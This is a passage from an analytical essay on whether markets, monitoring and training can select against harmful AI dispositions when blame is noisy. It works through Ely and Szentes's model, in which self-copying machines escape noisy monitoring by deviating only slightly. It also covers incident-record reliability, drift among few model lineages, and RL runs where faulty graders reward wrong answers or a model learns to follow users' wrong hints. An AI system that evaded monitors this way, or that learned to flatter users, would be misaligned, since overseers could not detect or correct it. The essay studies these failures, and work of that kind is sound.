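μ is the probability that the public records the opposite of the reputation someone earned, μₑ is the probability that a person who means to help fails to, and ε is the probability that observers mistake a refusal for help. If all three error rates are 10%, the left-hand side, which corresponds to net attribution, is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.65. Helping then survives only if the helper gives up less than 65% of what the recipient gains.

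The recording error has a factor of two because it gives some non-helpers a good reputation and some helpers a bad one. With no other errors and a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.2, the public could record the wrong reputation almost 40% of the time and helping would still be stable. At a ratio of 0.8, the limit falls to 10%. Glynatsi and colleagues also describe break-even rules, which they call equalizers. These give everyone the same payoff whether they help or not, so selection doesn't stop non-helpers from spreading by chance.

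A recent model of AI, in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, leads to the same number. In it, people reward an AI system with probability s if it serves them and with probability 1 − s if it serves only its own replication. The difference between these probabilities, r = 2s − 1, is 0 when people choose at random and 1 when they never err. If serving people uses a fraction c of a system's output and the reward is worth a fraction B, selection favours full service to people once people do better than chance and rB is at least c. When c/B is 0.2, s must be at least 0.6, which is the same 40% error rate. As in the earlier result on shared penalties, if serving people makes humanity richer and every AI lineage gains equally from that, the gain creates no selection for service.

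Being right 60% of the time is not a demanding standard, but it applies only when rewards follow behaviour in every period. In the model's second case, people give no regular rewards and only help systems recover after a failure that hits a whole lineage at once. Suppose that such failures occur in 2% of periods and that serving people reduces output by 10%. Even if no system can recover without human help, people would have to favour the right systems with about 86% accuracy before selection supports any service to people. With perfect accuracy, the mix that selection favours would still devote only 20% of actions to serving people. The incentive is weak because serving people reduces output in nearly every period, while human help comes in only one period in fifty.

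Retaliation also has to reach the cheat and not the whole community, which takes more detailed information, Nowak and Sigmund (2005) conclude in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*. They consider a community in which everyone stops helping as soon as anybody cheats. Cooperation would then collapse after the first mistake, and many innocent people would lose help. If instead each person reacts only to being cheated personally, the original cheat suffers only after many rounds. Errors in perception do less damage when everybody agrees on each person's reputation than when each observer keeps a separate list. The second case may apply to AI customers, who often learn of failures only from their own use.

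### Attribution can fade after it succeeds

The break-even rule treats net attribution as constant, but it can fall after selection succeeds. Where everyone helps selectively, people who help indiscriminately do just as well, because there is nobody to refuse. Indiscriminate helpers can then become more common by chance, and once there are enough of them, non-helpers can invade. In the model of AI systems and people, checking also lowers the payoff of those who do it. If the benefits of well-behaved AI reach everyone equally, the model predicts that those who check die out.

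A market could go through a similar cycle. As harmful models become rare, a customer who stops auditing models saves money and rarely suffers for it. If enough customers stop, net attribution falls below 0.2 and the trait returns. However, the prediction that checkers disappear assumes that individuals inherit the habit of checking. Courts, insurers and regulators can keep investigating after individual customers lose interest, and the paper states that it leaves out such institutions.

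### An economy of self-copying machines

These thresholds all assume a trait of fixed size. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) reaches a much bleaker result by letting the trait be arbitrarily small. It models an economy with hardware, electricity and a consumption good, where people want only the consumption good for its own sake. The supply of electricity is fixed. Each firm runs one unit of hardware, which is used up in one period, and decides how much electricity to give it. The software on the hardware then divides the output. A machine of type h turns the first h units into new hardware and the rest into consumption goods, and it copies its own software onto all the hardware it makes.

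Suppose a machine makes 1.5 units of output per period. A machine with h = 1 replaces itself and leaves 0.5 units for people. One with h = 1.01 makes 1% more machines and leaves 0.49 units. The efficient economy consists entirely of machines with h = 1. To test whether it is stable, Ely and Szentes add a few machines of another type, too few to affect prices, and check whether they multiply faster than the rest. They analyze three cases, which differ in how much buyers know about the machines.

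In the first case, AI is transparent. Buyers know the exact type of every machine, and each type has its own price. Every equilibrium then gives people as much consumption as possible, and at least some of these equilibria are stable. Ely and Szentes construct one in which any machine with h above 1 is worth nothing. A firm that owned one would use electricity on copies it couldn't sell, so it never supplies enough power for more than one copy. But if all types sell for the same price, firms have no reason to cut the power, and the excessive copiers spread even though buyers can identify them.

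In the second case, the black box, buyers can't tell machines apart, so all machines sell at the same price and receive the same amount of electricity. Any machine with h above 1 then outgrows the efficient type. In the only stable equilibrium, machines make only machines and people consume nothing. There are so many machines that each gets just enough electricity to produce one unit, which replaces the machine itself. No newcomer can do better, because there is no spare output to divert.

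In the third case, which lies between them, people see a public signal before buying a machine. The signal equals the number of machines its producer made plus random noise. Theorem 3 of the paper shows that even very precise signals don't give nearly the same result as transparency. However small the noise, the efficient economy is unstable, and the only stable equilibrium is the one with no consumption. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, call this a stark failure of the first welfare theorem, which says that competitive markets lead to efficient outcomes.

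### Why small deviations escape

The proof depends on which signals buyers treat as suspicious. Let the noise lie between −d and d. (The paper uses a instead of d, but a already stands for the returned share.) When every machine makes exactly one copy, signals range from 1 − d to 1 + d. Buyers expect all of these signals from efficient machines, so they pay the same price for any machine with a signal in that range. They can identify an excessive copier only if its signal is above 1 + d.

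Ely and Szentes then assume the worst for the invader, that people destroy all its offspring whenever it gives itself away. Its growth per generation is therefore at least the number of copies it makes multiplied by its chance of escaping notice:

h · G(1 + d − h)

where G(x) is the probability that the noise is no greater than x. For the efficient machine, h is 1 and G(d) is 1, so the expression equals 1. The question is whether it rises or falls as h increases from there. Its derivative is

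G(1 + d − h) − h · g(1 + d − h)

where g is the density of the noise, meaning how thickly its values cluster around a given point. At h = 1 this is 1 − g(d). Ely and Szentes assume a continuous density, which must fade to zero at the edge of the range, so g(d) is 0 and the derivative is 1. A machine that makes very slightly more than one copy therefore grows faster than the efficient machine.

In a simple case, the noise has a triangular density that peaks at zero and falls linearly to nothing at −0.1 and 0.1. A machine making a fraction x of extra copies is detected only if the noise lands within x of the upper edge. For x up to 0.1, the chance of that is x²/(2 × 0.1²).

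| Extra copies | Chance of detection | Lower bound on growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 1.001 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 2% | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 5% | 12.5% | 0.92 |

A machine that makes 1% extra copies loses about half of that gain to detection, so it still invades. At 5%, the worst-case bound is below 1 and no longer shows that the machine can invade, though it might still do so if people destroyed fewer of its offspring than the worst case assumes. Doubling a small deviation doubles its advantage but quadruples its risk, so a machine does better by deviating only slightly.

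The theorem sets no minimum speed for an invasion, which makes it less alarming in practice. With a noise range of 0.1, the bound peaks at about 1.005, for a machine making roughly 1% extra copies. At that rate a rare invader doubles its share in about 140 generations. If the noise range shrinks to 0.01, the peak is about 1.00005 and doubling takes nearly 14,000 generations. These speeds are minimums because the bound assumes the harshest treatment, in which people destroy every machine whose producer is detected. Under that treatment, monitoring that is ten times as precise makes the fastest invasion about a hundred times slower, but no improvement in monitoring makes the efficient economy stable.

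### How far the theorem reaches

The result depends on the noise's density at its edge. If the noise is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, that density is 5, and the derivative at h = 1 is 1 − 5, or −4. A machine making 1% extra copies then has a 5% chance of detection, and the bound on its growth is 1.01 × 0.95, or about 0.96. If people do destroy the offspring of every exposed machine, its growth equals this bound and it dies out. More generally, uniform noise between −d and d has density 1/(2d) at its edge, which exceeds 1 whenever d is below 0.5. The efficient economy is then stable, so monitoring again has a finite threshold.

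Uniform noise is probably the less realistic assumption, since large errors are usually rarer than small ones. Selection works less well under a bell curve than in the triangular case. A bell curve has no bounds, so an efficient machine could in principle produce any signal, and buyers who act only on signals an efficient machine could not produce would never act.

That pricing rule is the weaker part of the argument. Buyers in the model act against a machine only when its signal could not have come from an efficient one. Suppose the noise is triangular again, but people destroy the offspring of any machine with a signal above 1.09 instead of 1.10. An efficient machine exceeds the new limit by bad luck one time in 200, and a machine making 1% extra copies does so one time in 50. Their growth is then 0.995 and about 0.990, so the excessive copier loses ground. Smaller deviations also lose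 ground, but only barely. The stricter limit also destroys the offspring of half a percent of the efficient machines, which would have to make slightly more than one copy each to keep up their numbers.

Penalties in proportion to harm work even without a limit. Suppose a machine loses π units of growth for each unit of extra copying in its signal, and gains π units for each unit the signal is too low. If the noise averages zero, it cancels out, and a machine making a fraction x of extra copies gains x and loses πx on average. It therefore declines whenever π is above 1, however noisy the signal. If only a fraction n of the excess shows up in the average signal, the condition becomes nπ > 1, or n > 1/π. This is the break-even rule with a private benefit of x and a full penalty of πx. A penalty rate of π = 5 gives the familiar threshold of 0.2. If people can penalize high signals but can't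 credit low ones, efficient machines lose growth too. With symmetric noise and the whole excess in the signal, π then has to be above 2 to stop small deviations.

Competitive buyers would not impose either rule on their own, so the theorem is strongest as a claim about what prices can do without help. In the model's equilibrium, everyone knows that all machines on sale are efficient, so if one buyer rejected a machine for a high but possible signal, another would buy it at a discount. The penalty has to come from someone other than a price-taking buyer, such as a court or regulator, or from a market in which misbehaving machines turn up often enough to give buyers reason for suspicion.

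Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* raises other objections, in response to an earlier draft. It suggests dropping the assumption of constant returns to scale, under which doubling all inputs doubles output, because rising costs would hold back machines that do little except copy themselves. Rising costs might change where the process ends, but they would stop a rare invader at the start only if its costs rose faster than those of the machines around it. The post also objects that people in the model have only one strategy, which is to destroy any mutant they detect, and it proposes richer contracts between people and machines. No contract that acts only on impossible signals could be harsher than destruction, so a richer contract would have to improve on the model by acting on signals that are merely suspicious, as the two penalty rules do.

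Applying this to blame for AI failures is an inference. Ely and Szentes study noisy observation of output, but their model always attributes each signal to the right machine. A machine's excess can go undetected, but no other machine is penalized for it. The machines also spread by building copies of themselves, whereas AI products spread mostly because people pay for them.

How fast penalties grow with the trait does seem to matter here too. Many dispositions vary by degree, and for these the break-even rule compares the extra benefit of each small increase with the extra penalty. Suppose the trait's strength, z, runs from 0 to 1, and a lineage with z = 1 has the example's benefit of 0.02 and full penalty of 0.10. If both grow in proportion to z, the ratio of extra benefit to extra penalty is 0.2 at every level of the trait, and any net attribution above 0.2 pushes the trait towards zero.

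Now suppose that people overlook minor harms, so that the full penalty is 0.10z² while the benefit is still 0.02z. If net attribution n is the same for every z, a lineage's fitness relative to one without the trait is 0.02z − 0.10nz², which is highest at z = 0.1/n. Attribution can therefore limit the trait but not remove it. Selection favours a z of 0.1 when attribution is perfect, a third when net attribution is 0.3, and 1 when it is 0.1.

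Which case applies probably depends on the kind of harm. A court that awards damages for each dollar lost is close to the proportional case, at least for losses large enough to sue over. Customers who complain only about serious failures are closer to the second case. A chatbot that slightly overpraises everyone's business plan may never drive a customer away, even if the resulting bad decisions do more total harm than one spectacular failure would.

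## How much does chance matter when failures are rare and developers few?

The break-even rule compares average penalties, but buyers and regulators see only the incidents on record. Serious failures are rare enough that a harmful model can go a whole period without one while a harmless model has two accidents.

### What a handful of incidents reveals

Suppose, again using invented rates, that a harmful lineage causes an average of two serious incidents per period and a harmless one causes an average of one through ordinary error. If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, the number in a period follows a Poisson distribution, so the probability of exactly k incidents is λᵏe^(−λ)/k!, where λ is the expected number. The harmful lineage has a 14% chance of a period with no incidents, and the harmless one has a 26% chance of two or more. Over a single period, the harmful lineage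 has the worse record 61% of the time, the better record 18% of the time, and an equal record otherwise.

If an observer initially thinks a lineage is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, the period of observation multiplies the odds that it is harmful by about 0.37, and each incident doubles them. The probability that the lineage is harmful is then 27% after no incidents, 42% after one, 60% after two and 75% after three, which still leaves a one in four chance that it is harmless.

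*Reliability* is the fraction of the variance in recorded scores that comes from true differences between whatever is being scored. Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015), in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, used it to criticise a British government plan to rank English hospitals by avoidable deaths. Doctors were to review 2,000 deaths a year. Earlier work had found that about 5% of deaths were preventable, so the reviews would probably find around 100 cases across some 160 hospitals, or fewer than one per hospital. Abel and Lyratzopoulos then imagined a far better method, in which doctors reviewed 13 deaths per hospital and half of those deaths were avoidable. Chance alone would still give the worst-looking hospital 5.5 times as many avoidable deaths as the best-looking one.

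For the two types of lineage, the true rates of 2 and 1 are each 0.5 away from their mean of 1.5, so their variance is 0.25. A Poisson count has a variance equal to its expected value, so chance adds 1.5 on average:

reliability = 0.25 / (0.25 + 1.5) ≈ 0.14

Six-sevenths of the variation in the records is due to chance, so their reliability is one-seventh, or about 0.14. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Quality Indicators*, an analysis of Dutch breast cancer care, classes any reliability below 0.5 as low.

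### Lost attribution makes the remaining record noisier

If investigators trace only a fraction f of incidents, chosen at random, the recorded counts are still Poisson, but their expected values fall to 2f and f. The gap between the types shrinks in proportion to f, so the true variance shrinks with f². The chance variance shrinks only with f. Reliability becomes

0.25f² / (0.25f² + 1.5f) = f / (f + 6)

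which is about 0.03 when investigators trace a fifth of incidents. Losing attribution therefore reduces the penalty and also makes the surviving record a worse guide to who deserves it.

Observing for longer can make up for the second loss. Over T periods reliability is fT/(fT + 6), so tracing a fifth of incidents for five periods is as informative as tracing all of them for one. Reaching a reliability of 0.5 takes six periods when every incident is traced and thirty when only a fifth are. If a period is three months, thirty of them last seven and a half years, and a developer will probably have replaced the model several times by then.

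Blaming models at random makes incident records less reliable than blaming nobody, even though the two had about the same effect on selection through average penalties. Suppose investigators trace a fifth of incidents correctly and blame the other four-fifths on models picked at random from a large market. Each lineage then collects 1.2 undeserved incidents on average, which brings the expected records to 1.6 and 1.4. Compared with leaving the misattributed incidents unrecorded, the true variance stays at 0.01 but the chance variance rises from 0.3 to 1.5, so reliability falls to 0.007.

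### Choosing from a noisy ranking

Many buyers don't penalize each incident in proportion. They rank the available models and drop those at the bottom, as a purchasing department might keep the better half of its suppliers every year. Plant and animal breeders select in the same way, and they have a formula for the result, which Melchinger, Fernando and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing selection based on BLUPs or BLUEs in multiple sets of genotypes*, trace to the statistician Cochran. When the traits and the errors are both normally distributed, the size of the selection differential is

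i × σ × √reliability

where σ is the standard deviation of the true trait. The *selection intensity*, i, is the distance between the average record of the candidates kept and the average record of all candidates, in standard deviations of the record. It depends only on the fraction kept. For the better half it is 0.798, the value that *Prediction of Genetic Resistance for Scrapie in Ungenotyped Sheep* uses for choosing sheep.

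The formula contains the square root of the reliability because noise has two opposing effects. The lineages kept have records i standard deviations better than average, but only a fraction of that advantage, equal to the reliability, is real. The rest was luck and disappears in the next period. Noise also spreads the records out, raising their standard deviation to σ/√reliability. Multiplying i by the reliability and by this standard deviation gives the formula.

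When half of all lineages are harmful, σ is 0.5. The next table shows how many percentage points the harmful share falls if buyers keep the half of lineages with the fewest recorded incidents and choose at random among ties. The last column gives the exact Poisson result for comparison, because this trait has only two values and the counts are small whole numbers.

| Tracing of incidents | Expected record, harmful and harmless | Reliability | Drop by the formula | Exact drop |
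|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traced | 2 and 1 | 0.14 | 15.1 | 15.4 |
| A fifth traced, the rest unrecorded | 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.03 | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| A fifth traced, the rest blamed at random | 1.6 and 1.4 | 0.007 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Buyers who knew every lineage's type would keep no harmful ones, a drop of 50 points. The formula overestimates the drop in the second row because 74% of lineages have no recorded incidents, so buyers have to choose among them at random. All these drops are much larger than the 2.08 points in the running example because discarding half the lineages every period is very strong selection.

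Noise reduces the expected selection differential when buyers rank lineages by their records and drop the worse half. The number dropped is fixed, so each lineage that buyers drop through bad luck spares one they would have dropped for its faults. If each incident instead carries a separate fitness penalty, random penalties leave the expected differential almost unchanged, because an unlucky lineage loses business without making any other lineage safer.

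The breeders' formula also assumes that all records are equally accurate, which is untrue of AI models because some have far more users than others. A harmful model with a tenth of the usual number of deployments would average 0.2 incidents per period and have a clean record 82% of the time. A harmless model with the usual number would have a clean record only 37% of the time. Buyers who look for clean records will therefore tend to pick little-used models. Melchinger and colleagues describe the remedy for crops, which is to pull each estimate towards the average, moving less reliable ones further, and then apply the same cut-off to all of them. Buyers could do the same, but they would need to know how much each model is used.

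Stricter selection could offset some of the noise. Keeping only the best fifth raises the selection intensity, i, to 1.40. In a market with ten lineages, though, that leaves only two, and all later systems inherit their quirks.

### Luck among a few lineages

Biologists call a change in a trait's share through luck alone *drift*. Whether drift outweighs selection depends on the *selection coefficient*, the proportion by which a trait raises or lowers its carriers' fitness. Its symbol here is S, because the usual s already stands for the shared penalty. In the running example, S is 0.08 with perfect attribution and 0.01 when 30% of the penalty returns to harmful lineages and the rest leaks.

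Under the standard condition, drift dominates when the product of the *effective population size*, Nₑ, and the size of S is below 1, and selection dominates when it is above 1 (Casillas and Barbadilla 2017, *Molecular Population Genetics*). By that rule, selection dominates only with more than about 12 independent lineages when attribution is perfect, and more than 100 when the returned share is 0.3. Motoo Kimura's 1962 formula gives the chance that the harmful trait eventually takes over the market. For a trait that starts in half the lineages, it simplifies to 1/(1 + e^(NₑS)).

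| Effective number of lineages | Chance of takeover, perfect attribution | Chance of takeover, a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 49% |
| 10 | 31% | 48% |
| 20 | 17% | 45% |
| 100 | 0.03% | 27% |

With ten lineages and a returned share of 0.3, selection does barely better than a coin toss, so a disposition's spread does not show that the market rewards it. *Influenza Virus Drug Resistance* makes the same point about viruses, in which neutral and even harmful mutations sometimes become more common by chance.

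These percentages depend on a strong assumption. Nₑ is the size of an idealized Wright–Fisher population that would drift as much as the real one. In this model, the number of lineages stays fixed, and each place in the next period goes to a copy of a current lineage drawn at random, with fitter lineages more likely to be drawn. Over a third of the model's lineages vanish each period, and some others double or triple. Real customers mostly renew their contracts, so an AI market fluctuates less than the model, and its Nₑ can be much larger than its number of lineages.

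*Asynchronous abundance fluctuations can drive giant genotype frequency fluctuations* (Ascensao, Lok and Hallatschek, 2024) gives a version that allows for this. If luck affects each lineage independently, Nₑ is the number of lineages divided by the variance in growth that luck causes. In the earlier scandal example with twenty lineages, Nₑ is roughly 5,000 and NₑS is about 50, so the randomness of the penalties themselves is far too small to overpower selection.

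Other kinds of luck might also make drift dominate. A lineage can gain or lose customers because of a price cut, a better coding score or a deal to come preinstalled on phones, all of which may have nothing to do with the harmful trait. With ten lineages and an S of 0.01, drift dominates once such events typically move a lineage's growth by more than about 32% per period. Swings that large would be extraordinary if a period is a month, but seem quite possible in this industry if it is a year.

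### How many independent lineages are there?

Counting models is a very misleading way to judge how much chance matters, because many of them are related. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) arranges 1.86 million models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, into family trees in which many descend from a common base model. A fault in the base can pass to the whole family. In *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, Cebrian (2026) used the same data to study models that handle both images and text. Three parent models accounted for 48.9% of the recorded cases in which somebody fine-tuned one such model into another.

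Cebrian measures concentration by an effective number of parents, which is 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares. Five equal parents give 5, and one parent with nearly all the share gives close to 1. The same measure can be applied to companies. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports that two companies take 70% of what businesses spend on AI coding tools, with one far ahead of the other. The effective number of suppliers is therefore below about 4, no matter how many others share the rest. Agent platforms, the software on which companies build automated assistants, are slightly less concentrated. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports an August survey in which 162 businesses named a main platform. Of these, 33% chose OpenAI's, 24% Google's and 11% Anthropic's, so the effective number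 is at most 5.6. Platforms and coding tools aren't the same as models, and one company can sell several lineages, but both figures are much closer to five than to a hundred.

Separate companies may also build models with the same faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more similar between models that shared a provider or base architecture, but also between more accurate models from different providers. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten sets of questions. They scored each pair for shared wrong answers, with 0 meaning no more than chance would produce. Pairs whose writing had the most similar underlying patterns averaged 0.167, and the least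 similar pairs still averaged 0.086.

A third result comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about real events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. This result is weaker than it looks, because the errors of any competent forecasters would be somewhat correlated. When something happens that nobody expected, they are all wrong in the same direction.

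Lineages can share faults without sharing luck, and the two affect selection differently. Luck that affects every lineage equally leaves their market shares unchanged. Selection cannot make a fault less common if every lineage has it, because there is no lineage without it to gain share. Correlated errors are therefore better evidence that the market has little variation to select from than that drift is strong.

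The number of lineages could still change a great deal. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, considers the market's structure unsettled and describes four possible futures. In one, the cost of training capable models falls sharply and more companies catch up with the leaders. In another, each generation of models needs more computing power and capital than the last, and only the largest technology companies can compete.

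### What millions of deployments can and cannot fix

A defender of market selection can reasonably reply that although there may be only a few lineages, each has an enormous number of deployments, and all copies of a model share its dispositions. One customer might see a single incident in ten years, but someone who pooled every customer's records would see hundreds, enough to clearly show a twofold difference in rates.

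When failures are independent, more deployments make incident counts more reliable. With ten times as many deployments, a harmful lineage expects 20 incidents per period and a harmless one 10. The variance of the true rates rises a hundredfold, to 25, while the chance variance rises only tenfold, to 15, so reliability rises from 0.14 to 0.63. Researchers who compare hospitals use the same relation, the Spearman–Brown formula, to decide how many cases they need. *Electronic Clinical Quality Measures of Antibiotic Use in Hospitalized Adults* applied it to 109 American veterans' healthcare systems to find how many cases were needed for reliabilities from 0.6 to 0.9. More deployments can also compensate for poor tracing. With a hundred times the original number of deployments, reliability is 0.77 even if investigators trace only a fifth of the incidents.

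Besides a list of incidents, users of such a record need to know how many deployments each model has and what kind of work they do, or the most popular model will look like the most dangerous one. They need companies to log and report failures. The results also depend on the standard investigators use to decide each case, as the hospital example shows. Abel and Lyratzopoulos consider 100 deaths that each had a 20% chance of being preventable. Reviewers who count a death only if it was more likely than not preventable will record none, although better care would have saved about 20 people. If investigators apply that standard to AI failures, a model that may have caused many losses, but probably didn't cause any particular one, will have a clean record. Pooling more cases won't help, because the same error occurs in every one. Investigators would avoid it by adding up the estimated probabilities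 instead of the verdicts.

The weaker part of the reply is its assumption that failures are independent. Copies of a model run the same software and often receive the same update on the same day. If a bad update makes an agent delete files at ten companies, the record gains ten incidents but only one new piece of evidence about how often the developer ships bad updates. More deployments would increase the number of incidents from such an update without adding evidence about that rate.

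Suppose that in each period a common cause raises or lowers a lineage's whole incident rate, typically by 50%, and that these causes are independent across lineages. The next table compares how reliable one period's record is with and without these swings.

| Number of deployments, relative to the first example | Independent failures | With a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
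| 100 | 0.94 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.29 |

In the last column, reliability never rises above 0.29, however many deployments there are. More periods help if each brings a new cause, and with ten periods of very large records, reliability reaches 0.80. But this works only while the disposition stays the same, and a developer that retrains its model makes part of the old record irrelevant. Clustering makes a long-run rate harder to estimate, but it probably makes a single cause easier to identify, because ten companies with the same loss on the same day should find it easier to trace than one company on its own.

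Shared causes also limit how far large numbers can suppress drift. Ascensao and colleagues grew two closely related strains of the bacterium *E. coli* together and tracked each strain's share of the population. Tagged subgroups within a strain fluctuated about as much as random sampling predicts, but the balance between the two strains fluctuated many orders of magnitude more, because bacteria of the same strain tended to do well or badly together. In their equation, the variance from individual luck shrinks as the population grows, but the variance from luck shared within a strain does not. The balance shifts only when the strains fare differently, yet even with swings that were over 90% correlated, the remaining difference was enough to produce large shifts.

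The same equation applies to a market split evenly between one harmful and one harmless model, with half a million deployments each. Luck affecting individual deployments, even if it is as strong as in the Wright–Fisher model, typically moves the harmful share by only 0.05 percentage points per period. If each model's growth also swings by 10% per period for reasons that affect all its copies, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two models, luck moves the harmful share by about 1.1 points per period. That is more than four times the 0.25 points due to selection when the returned share is 0.3. Selection pushes in the same direction every period, while luck partly cancels out over time, so the total effect of selection catches up with that of luck after about 20 periods, or about 200 if the two models' swings are unrelated.

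## What do training experiments show about selection under faulty blame?

The effects of faulty blame on a population of models can take years to appear in a market, and nobody can rerun the market with better courts. Training a language model is a much faster kind of selection, and researchers can control how accurately blame is assigned and repeat the run.

### Answers as a population

In *reinforcement learning*, a model answers many questions, a grader scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Answers correspond to lineages in a market, scores to gains and penalties, and an answer's probability to a lineage's market share. Researchers can corrupt a known fraction of the scores and keep everything else fixed.

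Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, did this for training in which a program checks each answer, for instance by running code against a set of tests. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which the model writes a group of answers to the same question. The program scores each answer 1 or 0, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation. Training then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

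A checker can fail a correct answer or pass a wrong one. *Youden's index*, J, combines both errors. It is the fraction of correct answers that pass (the true positive rate) minus the fraction of wrong answers that pass (the false positive rate). If a set of tests passes 90% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones, J is 0.7. A perfect checker has a J of 1, a coin toss has a J of 0, and a checker with a negative J passes a larger fraction of wrong answers than of correct ones.

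J equals net attribution. If a failing grade counts as blame, a wrong answer gets blamed with probability 1 minus the false positive rate, and a correct answer with probability 1 minus the true positive rate. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives J.

### How fast bad answers disappear

Let p now be the probability that the model gives a bad answer to a particular question. Inside the model, p depends on a preference score z, through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A correct answer scores J more than a wrong one on average, or J/σ after the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the scores, σ. A training step therefore lowers z by an amount proportional to p(1 − p)J/σ. The factor p(1 − p) is there because the algorithm learns by comparing good answers with bad ones, and it can do so only when the model produces both. A small change in z then changes p by p(1 − p) times as much,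 so the factor appears twice:

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Biologists call this type of equation a *replicator equation* because each type's share grows or shrinks according to how its fitness compares with the average. Every other factor is positive, so bad answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J is 0, only chance changes their share.

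The market's selection differential has the same structure, but with p(1 − p) where training has its square, so training slows down more sharply when nearly every answer is bad. Leaving σ aside, a market in which 95% of deployments are harmful changes at about a fifth of its maximum speed, while training's squared factor falls to under 4% of its maximum at the same percentage. Both stop at exactly 100%, in training's case because a model that never produces a correct answer gives the algorithm nothing to reward.

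To test the equation, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 programming problems for training and 594 others for validation. The model wrote eight programs per problem, and a test suite checked whether each one was correct. The researchers flipped some of these results at random, at preset rates. Each run lasted 1,410 training steps, or two passes through the training problems, and they ran every setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

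| J | Wrong programs passed | Correct programs failed | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

Learning reversed when J crossed zero, as the equation predicts. The model still learned something from a grader that failed 70% of correct programs, because that grader never passed an incorrect one.

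The size of the reversal fits the equation much less well. At the model's starting accuracy, the equation implies that a J of −0.1 should change accuracy less than a third as fast as a J of 0.3 caused entirely by false passes. Yet the model gained 1.8 points at 0.3 and lost nearly all of its ability at −0.1. Rad and colleagues suggest this may be because a deteriorating model writes longer answers, and their software gave a zero to any answer that ran past the length limit. This would have failed more correct programs and pushed the true J below −0.1. Since −0.1 is also the only negative value they report, the experiment is better evidence for the change of direction than for any particular speed of collapse.

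In the two settings with a J of 0.3, failing good programs did less damage than passing bad ones, although J weights the two errors equally. Rad and colleagues connect this to their result on the final stage of training, but that result implies the opposite order, because bad answers disappear faster when the grader never fails a correct one. A better explanation is σ, the standard deviation of the scores. When 87% of programs are wrong, a grader that passes 70% of the wrong ones passes most of the group, so a pass means little. If a grader passes only correct programs, and few of those, each pass is rare and informative. At the starting accuracy, the equation gives the second grader about 2.3 times the initial speed of the first. This advantage comes from dividing the scores by σ, which no market does automatically, though buyers who know that a safety award is rarely given may come close.

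### Why "rate, not fate" depends on the bad trait being useless

Rad and colleagues sum up their theory as "rate, not fate", meaning that as long as J is positive, a faulty grader slows learning but does not change where it ends. If half of all answers are bad and the grader makes both errors equally often, a J of 0.5 halves the speed, so a developer could make up for it with about twice as much training. The experiment was too short to confirm that learning ends in the same place. Accuracy rose under every positive J, but after two passes it still ranged from 14.6% to 20.8%, and Rad and colleagues leave open where the runs would have ended.

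Even if the theory is right, it applies only to bad answers that have no advantage of their own. In this experiment, a wrong program was rewarded only when the grader passed it by mistake, so its private benefit and break-even attribution were both zero. Suppose the developer also rewards short programs, and wrong programs tend to be shorter, which gives them an average advantage of 0.2. The expected difference in score between correct and wrong programs becomes J − 0.2, so the break-even level is 0.2, as in the running example. Without the bonus, graders with a J of 0.3 and 0.1 would both improve the model, but at different speeds. With it, the first still improves the model and the second makes it worse. A developer or regulator who hears that noisy feedback only slows improvement should therefore ask how much reward the bad behaviour gets when nobody catches it.

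The slogan fails in a second case, which Rad and colleagues work out themselves. Developers often add a *KL penalty*, which pulls the model back towards an earlier version of itself, the reference model. Training then settles at a balance between the reward and the penalty instead of removing every bad answer, and that balance depends on J. For example, a reference model might have one kind of good answer and one kind of bad, and answer badly half the time. If the penalty would let a perfect grader reduce bad answers to 10%, their equation gives about 29% under the same penalty for a grader with a J of 0.3 and equal rates of both errors, and more training would not lower that figure.

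A market is similarly pulled back toward an old fault if new models keep acquiring it from shared training data or from each other. Selection removes the fault while transmission puts it back, so weaker attribution permanently raises the level of harm, even when selection works in the right direction.

### A habit that spread under a perfect grader

The experiment with arithmetic hints produced a trait that does have an advantage. Soubki and colleagues rewarded a small model only for correct answers, but it still learned to follow users' wrong suggestions.

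Their analysis begins by deriving the Price equation for training. The population consists of all pairs of a question and an answer, each weighted by its probability at step t, Prₜ. Every pair has a score s for the trait of interest, for example 1 if the answer agrees with the hint and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the pair's new probability divided by its old one:

ω = Prₜ₊₁ / Prₜ

The new average of the trait is then the old population's average of ω times the new score. Writing the new score as s + Δs and subtracting the old average gives a change of

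E[ωs] − E[s] + E[ωΔs]

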